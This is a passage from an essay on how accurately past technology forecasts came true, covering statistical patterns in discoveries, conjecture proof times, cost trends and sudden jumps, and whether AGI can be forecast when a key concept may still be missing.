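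The MIT Media Lab, which builds prototypes of future products, is a good example of being right too early. In his essay *Timing Technology*, Gwern Branwen reviews a 1987 book about the lab and finds that many of the lab's ideas became successful products, but often decades later and made by others. In the late 1970s, for instance, a forerunner of the lab filmed the streets of Aspen, Colorado, so that people could explore the town on a screen. Google launched Street View, a similar product, in 2007.

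Branwen argues that knowing an idea will work someday is of little use to an entrepreneur. If she starts too soon, the parts she needs will be too expensive or too slow, and if she waits until the timing is obvious to everyone, somebody else will have the market. His evidence is a set of memorable cases rather than a score, so it can't show how common such errors are. The lab had also built many of these technologies already. It misjudged when people would be able to buy them, which is a different question from when someone will find a missing idea.

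Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. But researchers can measure a dating error only if the event has happened. Suppose someone predicts that ten inventions will arrive in 2000. Three arrive earlier, three arrive later and four never arrive. The errors are balanced among the six that arrived, but the forecaster was too optimistic about seven of the ten, counting the four that never did. Forecasters are therefore probably more optimistic than these findings suggest.

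The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a failed forecast was wrong about the invention or only about its date. A forecast of human hibernation by 2000 got the date wrong, but nobody can yet say whether human hibernation will ever be achieved. Kott and Perconti found that 15 of their 81 forecasts were less than half true. They also judged that 72 of the 81 pointed to research that was still active and making progress, so at least six of those 15 did too. Some of these may turn out to have been early.

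Timing seems to have been the larger problem for experts, who did best at predicting whether an invention would arrive but did worse than trend methods at predicting when. The evidence is too weak to establish how much larger it was. Whether a forecast invention counts as having arrived depends on how long the checker waits, and some inventions may never arrive.

### Why the scores disagree

The main scores are hard to compare because each checker used a different standard:

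| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND panel, 1964 | 10 or more | Event within the stated range, or within 30% of the forecast period | about 16% |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | Judges' average rating of "good" or better | about 45% |
| Tauri Group's long-range technology forecasts | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
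| Technology forecasts in Mullins's documents | 10 or more | Event within the stated range, or within 30% of the forecast period | 37% |
| Military technology for 2020 | 20–30 | Tested system, product on sale or experimental use by 2020 | 76% |

Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain guided shell in 2020, and a company put one on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would call the forecast correct because the shell existed by 2020, but Fye and colleagues would call it wrong because their rule required the shell to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti also gave credit for partly true forecasts and didn't require any army to adopt the technology. Not requiring adoption was sensible, since armies often wait for a war before buying new weapons, but it makes a high score easier to get.

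A forecast may be right about when an invention will exist but wrong about how widely it will be used. Mullins gives the example of flying cars, which existed by 2010 but were not commonplace. The TechCast project forecast when 30% of potential users in industrial countries would have adopted a technology, a much stricter test than whether a working prototype existed. Kott and Perconti report that its ten-year forecasts were typically off by one to three years, although the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

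The Tauri Group's long-range forecasts scored 14% and Mullins's technology forecasts 37%. The same firm checked both in much the same way, so the scoring rules can't explain the gap. The choice of documents probably matters more. Among Mullins's sources, *Outlook for Space*, a 1970s NASA study, got 68% of its forecasts right, four times the rate of the RAND panel. NASA was partly forecasting its own projects, so it could help make its forecasts come true, as with the Moon landing.

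*Outlook for Space* also accounts for much of the apparent advantage of numerical trends. Mullins reports that 48% of the forecasts based on such trends were correct, compared with 38% of those based on models and 16% of those from experts. But half of the 38 correct trend forecasts came from *Outlook for Space*. Without them, the success rate for trends falls to about 37%, no better than that for models. The figure for experts comes from the RAND panel alone. Mullins's results are therefore weak evidence about which method works best, although the earlier database, which drew on many more documents, also favoured trends.

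Judges can disagree about the same list of predictions. Supporters of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who writes about the future, claim that 86% of his predictions have come true, counting 115 of 147 as right and another 12 as nearly right. Dan Luu, a programmer, checked the list behind this claim and got 7%. The gap is too large to come from a few borderline cases. Luu accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up", or choosing whichever reading of the facts makes progress look fastest.

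Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within a decade, which would mean people's remaining years never ran out. Life expectancy was actually rising at the time by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 he expected growth to pass one year per year around 2029, so his predicted date had become about 18 years later over a period of 15 years.

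Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia to avoid choosing people he already knew to be good or bad. None did well. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% of his predictions right, and the futurist Patrick Dixon got 10%. For contrast, Luu added some people whose predictions he remembered as good, which he admits may bias the comparison. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who wrote about his own industry, got 50% right. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

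Caplan's score is a reminder that anyone can do well by picking easy questions. The forecast "No cure for the common cold will be on sale next year" would have been correct every year so far, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict when a cure would arrive. Comparing forecasters' percentages means little unless their questions were about equally hard, and it is difficult to judge afterwards how hard a question seemed at the time.

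Holden Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes another attempt to avoid hand-picked successes. He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three had thought hard about technology and were not famous simply because their forecasts had come true. Among the predictions Arb could call right or wrong, slightly under half of Asimov's and Clarke's were right, and Heinlein did worse. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

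In a 1964 article, Asimov described the world of 2014, including telephones with screens on which people would read documents and books. Newspapers in 2014 praised the article as remarkably accurate, but they quoted only its best predictions. A full count also includes the ones they left out.

### Accuracy without probabilities

None of these percentages measures calibration. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the lack of stated probabilities as one of several reasons for concluding that old long-range forecasts can teach us little. Most such forecasters didn't indicate how sure they were, or used words like "possibly", which readers interpret very differently.

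Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to giving numbers. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90–95 per cent" of the estimates on their list of a hundred "very likely" innovations. They called a second list of 25 less likely innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser takes this to mean probabilities of between 17% and 83%, so each innovation on the first list should have had more than 83%. If they gave each of the hundred 90% and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. Even if "very likely" meant only 65%, their score would have been 0.29.

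Muehlhauser also points out that hardly any of these studies has a proper benchmark. No one polled educated people in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, which would have shown how much Kahn and Wiener's research added. The Tauri Group compared its forecasts with random guesses and found that most methods did better, but Muehlhauser doesn't find this convincing. Random guessing is a poor benchmark for dates because its score depends on the range of years the checker chooses. If a device arrives in 2000, a year picked at random between 1971 and 2020 is more likely to be close than one picked between 1971 and 2070.

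Only one of the older studies has a natural benchmark, and it is small. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions were correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the panel probably knew something, but the developments may also have been fairly easy to predict.

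Newer forecasts avoid some of these problems because people now write down probabilities in advance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, for example, may give a 70% chance that a project will reach a certain milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, scored such forecasts for calibration and found that those with longer horizons were no less accurate. This is encouraging, but the staff chose their own questions, and they may have asked about the distant future only when they thought they had some basis for a forecast. Predicting whether a funded project will meet its next goal is also more like predicting when the lighter bicycle will be ready than predicting a cold cure.

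Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) studied longer-range forecasts, using probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years later. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The nuclear forecasts were about a weapon that already existed, so they leave open whether anyone can give good probabilities for a first invention decades ahead.

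### Inventions missing from the lists

All these studies start from existing forecasts, so they can't count inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a far more serious limitation than their judges' disagreements, and say that most of the research shares it. An army may suffer more from failing to foresee a new weapon than from preparing for one that never comes.

A forecaster can score well and still miss most of the important inventions. Suppose that in 1967 she predicted that ten inventions would arrive by 2000, and eight did, along with forty equally important ones she hadn't listed. Her score would be 80%, but she would have foreseen only eight of the 48 inventions, or one in six.

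Checkers exclude still more of the unfamiliar cases because they have to discard forecasts that are too vague to judge, and people are often vague about things that don't exist yet. Of the forecasts clear enough to assess, the Tauri Group could verify only about half, and Mullins's team only 57%. The unverified forecasts may have been less accurate, since researchers can't find a launch date for an invention that never appeared.

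Correct forecasts can also leave out most of what later matters. One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list was cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". The hint about the design was also good, since optical fibres are light pipes. But the item described the network's function and included almost nothing about what people would invent once they had one, such as search engines, online shopping and spam filters.

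These records are therefore good evidence against the view that nobody can ever forecast a new technology decades ahead. They are much less useful for judging Kay and King's example, because an invention nobody had described, like the wheel, could never have been on a list to check. To count the inventions that forecasters missed, someone who hadn't seen the forecasts would have to list the important inventions of a period. That person would have to decide whether the smartphone is one invention or several dozen, much as the patent examiner had to decide how to sort her files.

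## Statistical patterns in when inventions and proofs arrive

Researchers can also look for regularities in when past inventions arrived, including those nobody predicted. The champagne producer in Knight's example can't tell which bottles will burst, but he can plan for the loss because the share that bursts hardly changes. If breakthroughs are regular in the same way, a forecaster could estimate the probability of one without knowing what the idea will be.

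### Several inventors at once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone. Kevin Kelly writes in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that Gray applied three hours before Bell, but Brian Potter, in a passage on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says Bell was ahead by a few hours. People would probably have had telephones at about the same time even if one of the two men had never been born. This is an example of multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or discovery at about the same time.

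In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. They said the list "could be extended considerably", as quoted in Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. Six men, for example, claimed to have been the first to run a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought inventions were inevitable once the preconditions were in place, but could not be known in advance.

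The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961 and argued that discoveries with a single discoverer are the ones that need explaining. He thought most of them would have been made more than once if news of the first discovery had not stopped everyone else. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard recalled dropping a set of questions when he saw that others had started on them. In 1974 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American scientists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. According to *What Technology Wants*, 46% said this had happened once or twice and 16% said three times or more. These figures rely on the scientists' own judgment, and some may have been too quick to see their idea in someone else's paper.

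### How many discoverers an idea should have

A simple model gives an idea of how often multiples should occur by chance. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular idea, and none of them affects the others. On average, one person will find it. The chance that nobody does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. More generally, if an idea has μ independent discoverers on average, the chance that exactly k people find it is close to

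P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

The Poisson distribution, which describes how many radium atoms decay in a second, can also model how many people independently discover each idea. With a mean of one discoverer per idea, 37% of ideas have no discoverer, 37% have one and 26% have two or more.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared this model with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had studied, assuming 1,000 ideas and a mean of one:

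| People who found the idea | Ideas expected out of 1,000 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | cannot be counted |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The match is good except in the last two rows, which have more cases than predicted, probably because some ideas are much easier to find than others. The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined several lists into 1,546 cases and again found a Poisson pattern. He also found that the most eminent scientists took part in the most multiples. Lord Kelvin, for example, was involved in 30.

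Kelly treats Simonton's result as evidence that inventors are interchangeable and their inventions inevitable. The first claim is reasonable, but the model doesn't support the second. With a mean of one discoverer per idea, 42% of the ideas that are discovered have more than one discoverer, but more than a third of all ideas are never discovered. For an idea to have a 99% chance of being discovered, the mean would have to be about 4.6. There would then be about three triple discoveries for every two double ones, but Merton found more than three doubles for every triple.

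Merton could reply that there are few triples because the second and third researchers give up when they hear about the first, which would make the true mean higher than the lists suggest. The lists can't show whether he is right, because nobody can count undiscovered ideas. An idea that everyone misses in one decade may also turn up in the next, so a high rate of multiples is better evidence about when an idea will come than about whether it was bound to come.

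It helps a forecaster to know how much later an invention would have arrived without its first inventor. Adam Jaffe studied patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions and found that in 70% of them, both sides could prove they had working models within a year of each other. But such disputes rarely arise unless the inventions are close together in time, so the figure for all inventions must be lower. It also seems to vary by field. Jay Walker, who runs a company that thinks up ideas to patent, told Kelly that others had already thought of nearly every online shopping tool his staff devised, but only about a third of their ideas for games.

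### What counts as the same invention

Counts of multiples, meaning inventions that more than one person made independently, depend on how broadly someone describes each invention. Historians have listed 23 people who made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, but the bulbs had different filaments, shapes and electrical supplies. All 23 made the same invention if it is described as "a lamp that glows when current heats a wire", but there may be no multiple if the description is detailed enough to build from.

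A better example comes from the Second World War, because secrecy kept the inventors apart. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each worked out the four-factor formula, which helps physicists calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. The historian Spencer Weart compared their versions and found that they differed in notation, assumptions and emphasis. Only two teams used the formula in their experiments, one of which went on to build the atomic bomb, while the other four treated it only as theory.

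A forecaster who knew about fission in early 1939 could have expected several groups to find such a formula within a few years, but she could not have predicted from the multiple discoveries which group would put it to use. Kelly accepts much of this. He thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable but its materials and shape were not. In other words, people can sometimes forecast whether and when an invention will arrive, but only roughly what it will be.

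His word "inevitable" is still too strong. In an earlier essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*, he admits that convincing proof would require running history again. He relies instead on steady trends, multiple discoveries, and the similar order in which separate continents developed their technologies. The wheeled figures of ancient Mexico are weak evidence against that similar order, since carts never followed them.

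Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that independent discoveries of the same thing suggest a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. This helps forecasters only if they can list what is necessary beforehand. They could have done so for the electric railway, because both components were already on sale. Nobody can list what a cure for the common cold requires, so if no cure comes, anyone can say afterwards that something necessary must have been missing.

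### How long conjectures wait for a proof

Mathematicians often publish a conjecture, a statement they suspect is true, long before anyone proves it. This makes mathematics well suited to studying waiting times, because the question has a start date and people can usually agree on when it was answered. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) list some well-known examples in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*. The Burnside conjecture was open from 1902 to 1962, the Heawood conjecture from 1890 to 1968, the Weil conjectures from 1949 to 1973, and the Adams conjecture only from 1963 to 1971.

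The average of those four waits is about 43 years, but it is not a good estimate of how long an open conjecture will take, because a list of solved problems leaves out the ones still waiting for a proof. Readers raised this objection in 2010, when Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved problems to make a forecast in New Scientist. They gave about a 50% chance that somebody would settle "P versus NP", the question of whether computers could quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, by 2024.

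Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia's list for which they found dates. By January 2012, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of them, and 84 were still open. In the simplest model that fitted reasonably well, each open conjecture had a constant chance of about 1% a year of being resolved.

Under that model, the average wait is 100 years. Half of all conjectures are resolved within 69 years and about 10% within the first ten. The model also implies that a conjecture that has been open for 250 years has the same 1% chance of being resolved next year as one stated last week. This is hard to believe, since a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for 250 years is probably harder than average.

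Hisano and Sornette also tried curves that allow for this, and these fit their data about as well as the constant model did. One was a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the waiting times follow a bell curve. With their fitted values, a conjecture that has been open for 50 years has about a 1.1% chance of being resolved in the next year, much as in the constant model. After 300 years the chance is only about 0.5%. The two models therefore give quite different forecasts for an old problem.

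Hisano and Sornette had more serious doubts about the record itself. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population. At that rate, half of all conjectures are less than 35 years old. Few are a century old, so most of the solved ones will have been solved quickly, even if a typical conjecture takes a long time. The list also probably omits many conjectures that were proved within a few years, before they could become famous. Hisano and Sornette decided that conditions had changed too much, and that they had too little data, to draw a meaningful conclusion. The rate at which conjectures are solved may change again, because mathematicians now have computers and AI systems have begun to attempt open problems.

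They nevertheless gave a best guess of 41% for the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, saying that they had allowed for the growing number of mathematicians. They don't show the calculation, but a constant 1% chance each year also gives 41% over the whole period from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem, to 2024. By 2012 most of that period had passed without a solution, and the same rate gives only about 11% for the remaining 12 years. The year 2024 ended without an accepted proof, which favours 11% over 41% by about 1.5 to 1, so the outcome is only weak evidence about which forecast was better.

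### Andrew Wiles's last look

Pierre de Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem in about 1637. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, but a colleague checking it found a gap. On 19 September 1994, after more than a year of failed repairs, Wiles was close to giving up. He took one more look to understand why his method didn't work and suddenly saw how to close the gap.

Some critics of forecasting say Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that nobody can estimate how near a discovery is. Wiles knew more than anyone else about the gap in his proof, yet he was most discouraged just before he fixed it. Wilbur Wright was similarly discouraged in 1901, two years before the brothers' first powered flight. If Wiles couldn't tell how close he was, the critics argue, then outsiders who give probabilities for discoveries are only describing their feelings.

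But a forecast for one morning is different from a forecast for several years. Even someone who was certain that Wiles would succeed within two years, but didn't know when, would have given any particular morning a chance of about 1 in 730. She would have been as surprised as he was on the day, even though her forecast was good. Wiles despaired but didn't state a probability, and he still took the last look.

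His experience is what the constant-chance model predicts. If the chance of success is the same every day, the day before a solution looks like any other, and nobody can feel the solution getting close. The critics are right that this makes precise dates impossible. With a constant 1% chance a year, 90% of waits fall between 5 and 300 years. That range is too wide to plan around, but we can still say that a proof next year is unlikely. Fermat's theorem took about 357 years to prove, and the model predicts a wait at least that long for nearly 3% of conjectures.

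### How costs fall

Forecasts are much more precise for technologies that people already make and sell. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They forecast later costs using only the data from before various past dates, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

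*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) tested six rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. Moore's law says that cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Wright's law says that cost falls by a steady percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind. The two are hard to separate because production usually grows by a steady percentage each year too, so they make similar predictions. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's law was only slightly better.

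Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of this year's cost, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. A bad year shifts the whole future path, because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. To forecast the cost τ years ahead, they took the latest cost and added τ times the average change over the last m years. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

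τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year. With five past changes, the formula gives 10 for a forecast 5 years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it is about three times as large at 20 years as at 5. With 33 past changes, the 20-year error would be a little over half what it is with five.

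Farmer and Lafond checked this on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but they were larger overall, because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another. They corrected for this and applied the method to solar panels, which had cost 82 cents a watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. The middle estimate for 2030 was about 15 cents a watt, with roughly a 5% chance that panels would cost more than in 2013.

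This kind of forecast gives a full range of outcomes with a tested error, which Kay and King say people can't usually do. However, it needs a history of costs. Farmer and Lafond's main test used six years of data before each forecast, and Nagy and colleagues required at least ten. A cold cure has no past prices for estimating the drift or the shocks. The price history of solar panels begins only after the solar cell was invented, so it can't show how anyone would have predicted that invention.

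Even for existing products, the test slightly favored the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because they showed no clear improvement over the whole period. Someone making a forecast at the start would not have known which ones to drop.

A trend can still help predict when an invention will arrive if the missing part is a measurable improvement. Cayley's aeroplane needed an engine with enough power for its weight. Anyone who had recorded the best engines each year from 1810 could have projected when one would be good enough. But by the time engines were nearly good enough, the main obstacle was steering, which those records would not have covered.

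### Sudden jumps

A trend that often breaks is a poor basis for forecasts. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measured the size of each break in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a jump of 95 years. The investigation called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke it.

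They examined 38 trends and found 63 events that caused jumps of at least ten years. Only ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships |
| First and second Atlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
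| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy of an explosive for its weight |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature at which a material conducts without resistance |

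Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. AI Impacts regards this as a loose upper limit, because its researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Sempere supposes that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8%.

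AI Impacts found an average of one large robust jump per trend every thousand years. At that rate, a trend would have about a 2% chance of such a jump during a 20-year forecast. But several trends go back many centuries, and nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987, so the average probably understates the risk in modern times.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend fitted to earlier records. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a trend of steady percentage growth. But ships had been growing faster and faster, and it was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this. The ship was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

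Grace argues that a careful observer could have predicted one of these jumps. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Rocket speeds were rising smoothly, and faster than aeroplane speeds, and the jump came when they reached that threshold. Anyone following both trends could have seen that weapons would cross the ocean either at aeroplane speed or at many times that speed.

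Before nuclear weapons, explosives took about a thousand years to improve from half the power of TNT to twice its power for the same weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the history of chemical explosives, because the energy came from a different source. Szilard expected something of the kind, but he reasoned from physics.

However, counting these jumps is different from counting breakthroughs. The Paris Gun fired a shell about 25 miles up when the previous known record was about one mile, but Grace suspects that such guns had been possible for some time and were not worth building. Penicillin was a breakthrough, but it caused no jump in the trend in American syphilis deaths. The Wrights' first aeroplane couldn't cross the Atlantic, so it caused no jump in the speed of transatlantic travel.

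### One new thing leading to another

Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible, in which each new thing changes what can come next, raised doubt about whether novelty arrives at a predictable rate. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) turned the idea into a testable model. The model is an urn of coloured balls, like the one Zabell used to explain De Morgan's rule, except that drawing a colour for the first time adds other new colours to the urn.

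Someone draws a ball at random from an urn, puts it back and adds ρ more of the same colour. If the colour has never come up before, she also adds ν + 1 balls in colours new to the urn. The copies make familiar things more common, and the new colours stand for the possibilities that a novelty opens up. If ρ is larger than ν, the number of different colours seen in N draws grows roughly as N^(ν/ρ).

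Suppose she adds four copies each time and three new colours after each novelty, so that ρ is 4 and ν is 2. The number of colours then grows as the square root of the number of draws. Between the 100th draw and the 10,000th, the chance that the next colour is new falls to about a tenth. In De Morgan's urn, where one novelty doesn't make another more likely, it would fall to about a hundredth.

Tria and colleagues compared the model with words in books, songs played online, edits to Wikipedia pages, and tags on web pages. In all four, new items kept appearing at a slowly falling rate, as the model predicts. They also came in clusters. For instance, a listener who found one song by an artist tended to play others soon afterwards. When the researchers shuffled the entries, most of this clustering disappeared.

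So the rate of novelty can follow a smooth curve even while the set of possibilities keeps growing, which partly answers the doubt raised by Kauffman's argument. But most of these novelties are small. A song that is new to one listener may be fifty years old, and a new Wikipedia page is a much smaller novelty than a new kind of engine. Tria and colleagues only speculate that major inventions behave the same way. *Waves of novelties in the expansion into the adjacent possible* also points out that the earliest items in this model always keep most of the attention. The model therefore can't explain how a newcomer such as the car overtakes the horse.

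The clusters matter for forecasts that assume a constant rate. If one breakthrough makes related ones more likely, a forecaster should raise her probability for a cold cure when somebody cures another stubborn virus, and expect long quiet periods as well as busy ones. The model is also expressed in draws rather than years, so she would still need to know how many attempts researchers make each year to get a date from it.

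Other researchers have tried to predict which ideas will come next, as well as how many. In 2025 Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn published a method that learns from more than 21 million scientific papers which concepts researchers have already studied together, then predicts which untried pairs will lead to highly cited work. Given one pair that later led to such work and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly more than nine times in ten in most tests. However, the method doesn't predict what anyone will find by combining the concepts. Both concepts also have to appear in existing papers, so it could have paired "sledge" with "roller" but could not have suggested a concept that nobody had yet written about.

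## Whether the wheel argument applies to advanced AI

Some critics of AI forecasts think artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on a concept nobody has thought of yet, and which a method like Gu and Krenn's could not suggest. If they are right, AGI is like the wheel in Kay and King's argument, because nobody can say how likely AGI is to arrive by 2040 without knowing the missing concept, and anyone who knew it could start building AGI.

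### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes the general case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation of how something works, and a prophecy if it is about something nobody can know yet. Someone who knows how revolvers work can predict the chance that one with a single bullet in its six chambers will fire. But Deutsch thinks no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens.

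Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* calls Deutsch a follower of Popper, but Deutsch goes further and rules out probabilities. Taken literally, his rule would forbid Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of solar panel prices. Panels get cheaper partly because engineers keep learning how to make them, and nobody can say beforehand what they will learn. Yet Farmer and Lafond could still forecast a range of prices and measure how large the errors of such forecasts usually were. Deutsch could reply that cheaper panels need only small improvements and that he means bigger discoveries. That seems fair, but to apply his rule to AGI, somebody would then have to show that AGI needs one.

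A forecaster can also allow for discoveries she can't describe. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply. Even without foreseeing artificial fertilizer, he could have given some probability to people finding a way to grow much more food on the same land. A commenter in *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, makes this point in reply to Deutsch and adds that nobody can expect the future to be better than she expects without contradicting herself. A forecaster who thinks her estimates are too gloomy because they leave out future discoveries should raise them.

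In an interview that Walker published as *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch argues against the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities. Someone who accepts his argument will also object to credences about elections, so it is no special reason to distrust forecasts of AGI.

Two critics of longtermism have used similar arguments. Masrani, in *Against Longtermism* (2020), attacked the view of the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the best option is usually the one with the best effects on the very distant future. He objected that nobody can calculate the expected value of those effects when so much depends on knowledge people don't have yet. Chugg, in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, built on this and argued that no observation could refute the estimates. Both objections are much stronger for forecasts about the year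 3000 than for forecasts about the next ten years, because less new knowledge will arrive in ten years and people will be able to check the forecasts afterwards.

### The size of the gap

In an online debate, a critic who compared AGI to Wiles's proof wrote that every forecast of AGI has to allow for discoveries not yet made, and that nobody knows how much is left to discover until somebody has discovered it. AI researchers might be as close as Wiles was on the morning he completed his proof, or they might lack a whole branch of physics.

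An opponent offered the critic a bet on whether a commercial fusion power plant would be running by 2030. The critic could take either side and would get back about a hundred times his stake if he was right. The opponent asked whether he really wouldn't care which side he took. The critic admitted that he would lean one way, but said this revealed only his feelings, not the state of the science.

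The critic's choice would show only whether his credence was above or below 50%, but the opponent could narrow it down by changing the payouts. If a "yes" paid a hundred times the stake and a "no" paid only twice the stake, the critic would be indifferent between them at a credence of about 2%. Kay refuses bets because the person offering them probably knows more, but that reason has little force here because the critic picks the side. In the original offer, he could put £1 on each side and be sure of a profit of about £98.

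The wager is good evidence that people who refuse to state a probability still lean one way, but it doesn't show that they have good reason to. The critic said that an astrologer can produce numbers too, and that even a tally of his own past breakfasts would be no better than the astrologer at predicting whether he would have coffee or tea, because he might discover a new tea. This can be tested with Brier scores, which are lower for better forecasts. If he has coffee on 80 mornings out of 100, someone who says 80% every day scores 0.16, while an astrologer who picks coffee or tea at random and claims to be certain scores about 0.5.

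When pressed, the critic accepted that people can forecast next year's computer chips, because engineers would mostly be refining what they already know. He granted that he might look like he was changing his claim to avoid the objection. With this exception, his argument applies to AGI only if building it takes more than refining existing knowledge.

Another sceptic was drawn to the idea that predicting AGI requires the knowledge needed to build it, yet he put the chance of AGI within seven years at less than 0.1%. He later cut his figure from 0.1% to 0.02%, explaining that AGI seemed no less likely to him than before and that the new number was a better match for the same feeling. This supports Kay and King's complaint that such numbers mislead people, since readers would naturally think he had changed his mind.

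However, the wheel argument doesn't support his confidence, because if nobody can know how large the gap is, he can't know that it is large.

### How well people can describe AGI

People have had a functional description of AGI for about seventy years. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence suggested that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1965 I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Neither he nor the Dartmouth group knew how to build such a machine, but they had evidence that a physical system could be intelligent, because human brains are, much as Cayley knew from birds that something heavier than air could fly.

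People have conceived of AGI without knowing how to build it, much as Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew which element would work. AGI is therefore different from the wheel for people who had never thought of one. But the description of AGI is vague, so forecasters who want to score their answers have to make it more precise.

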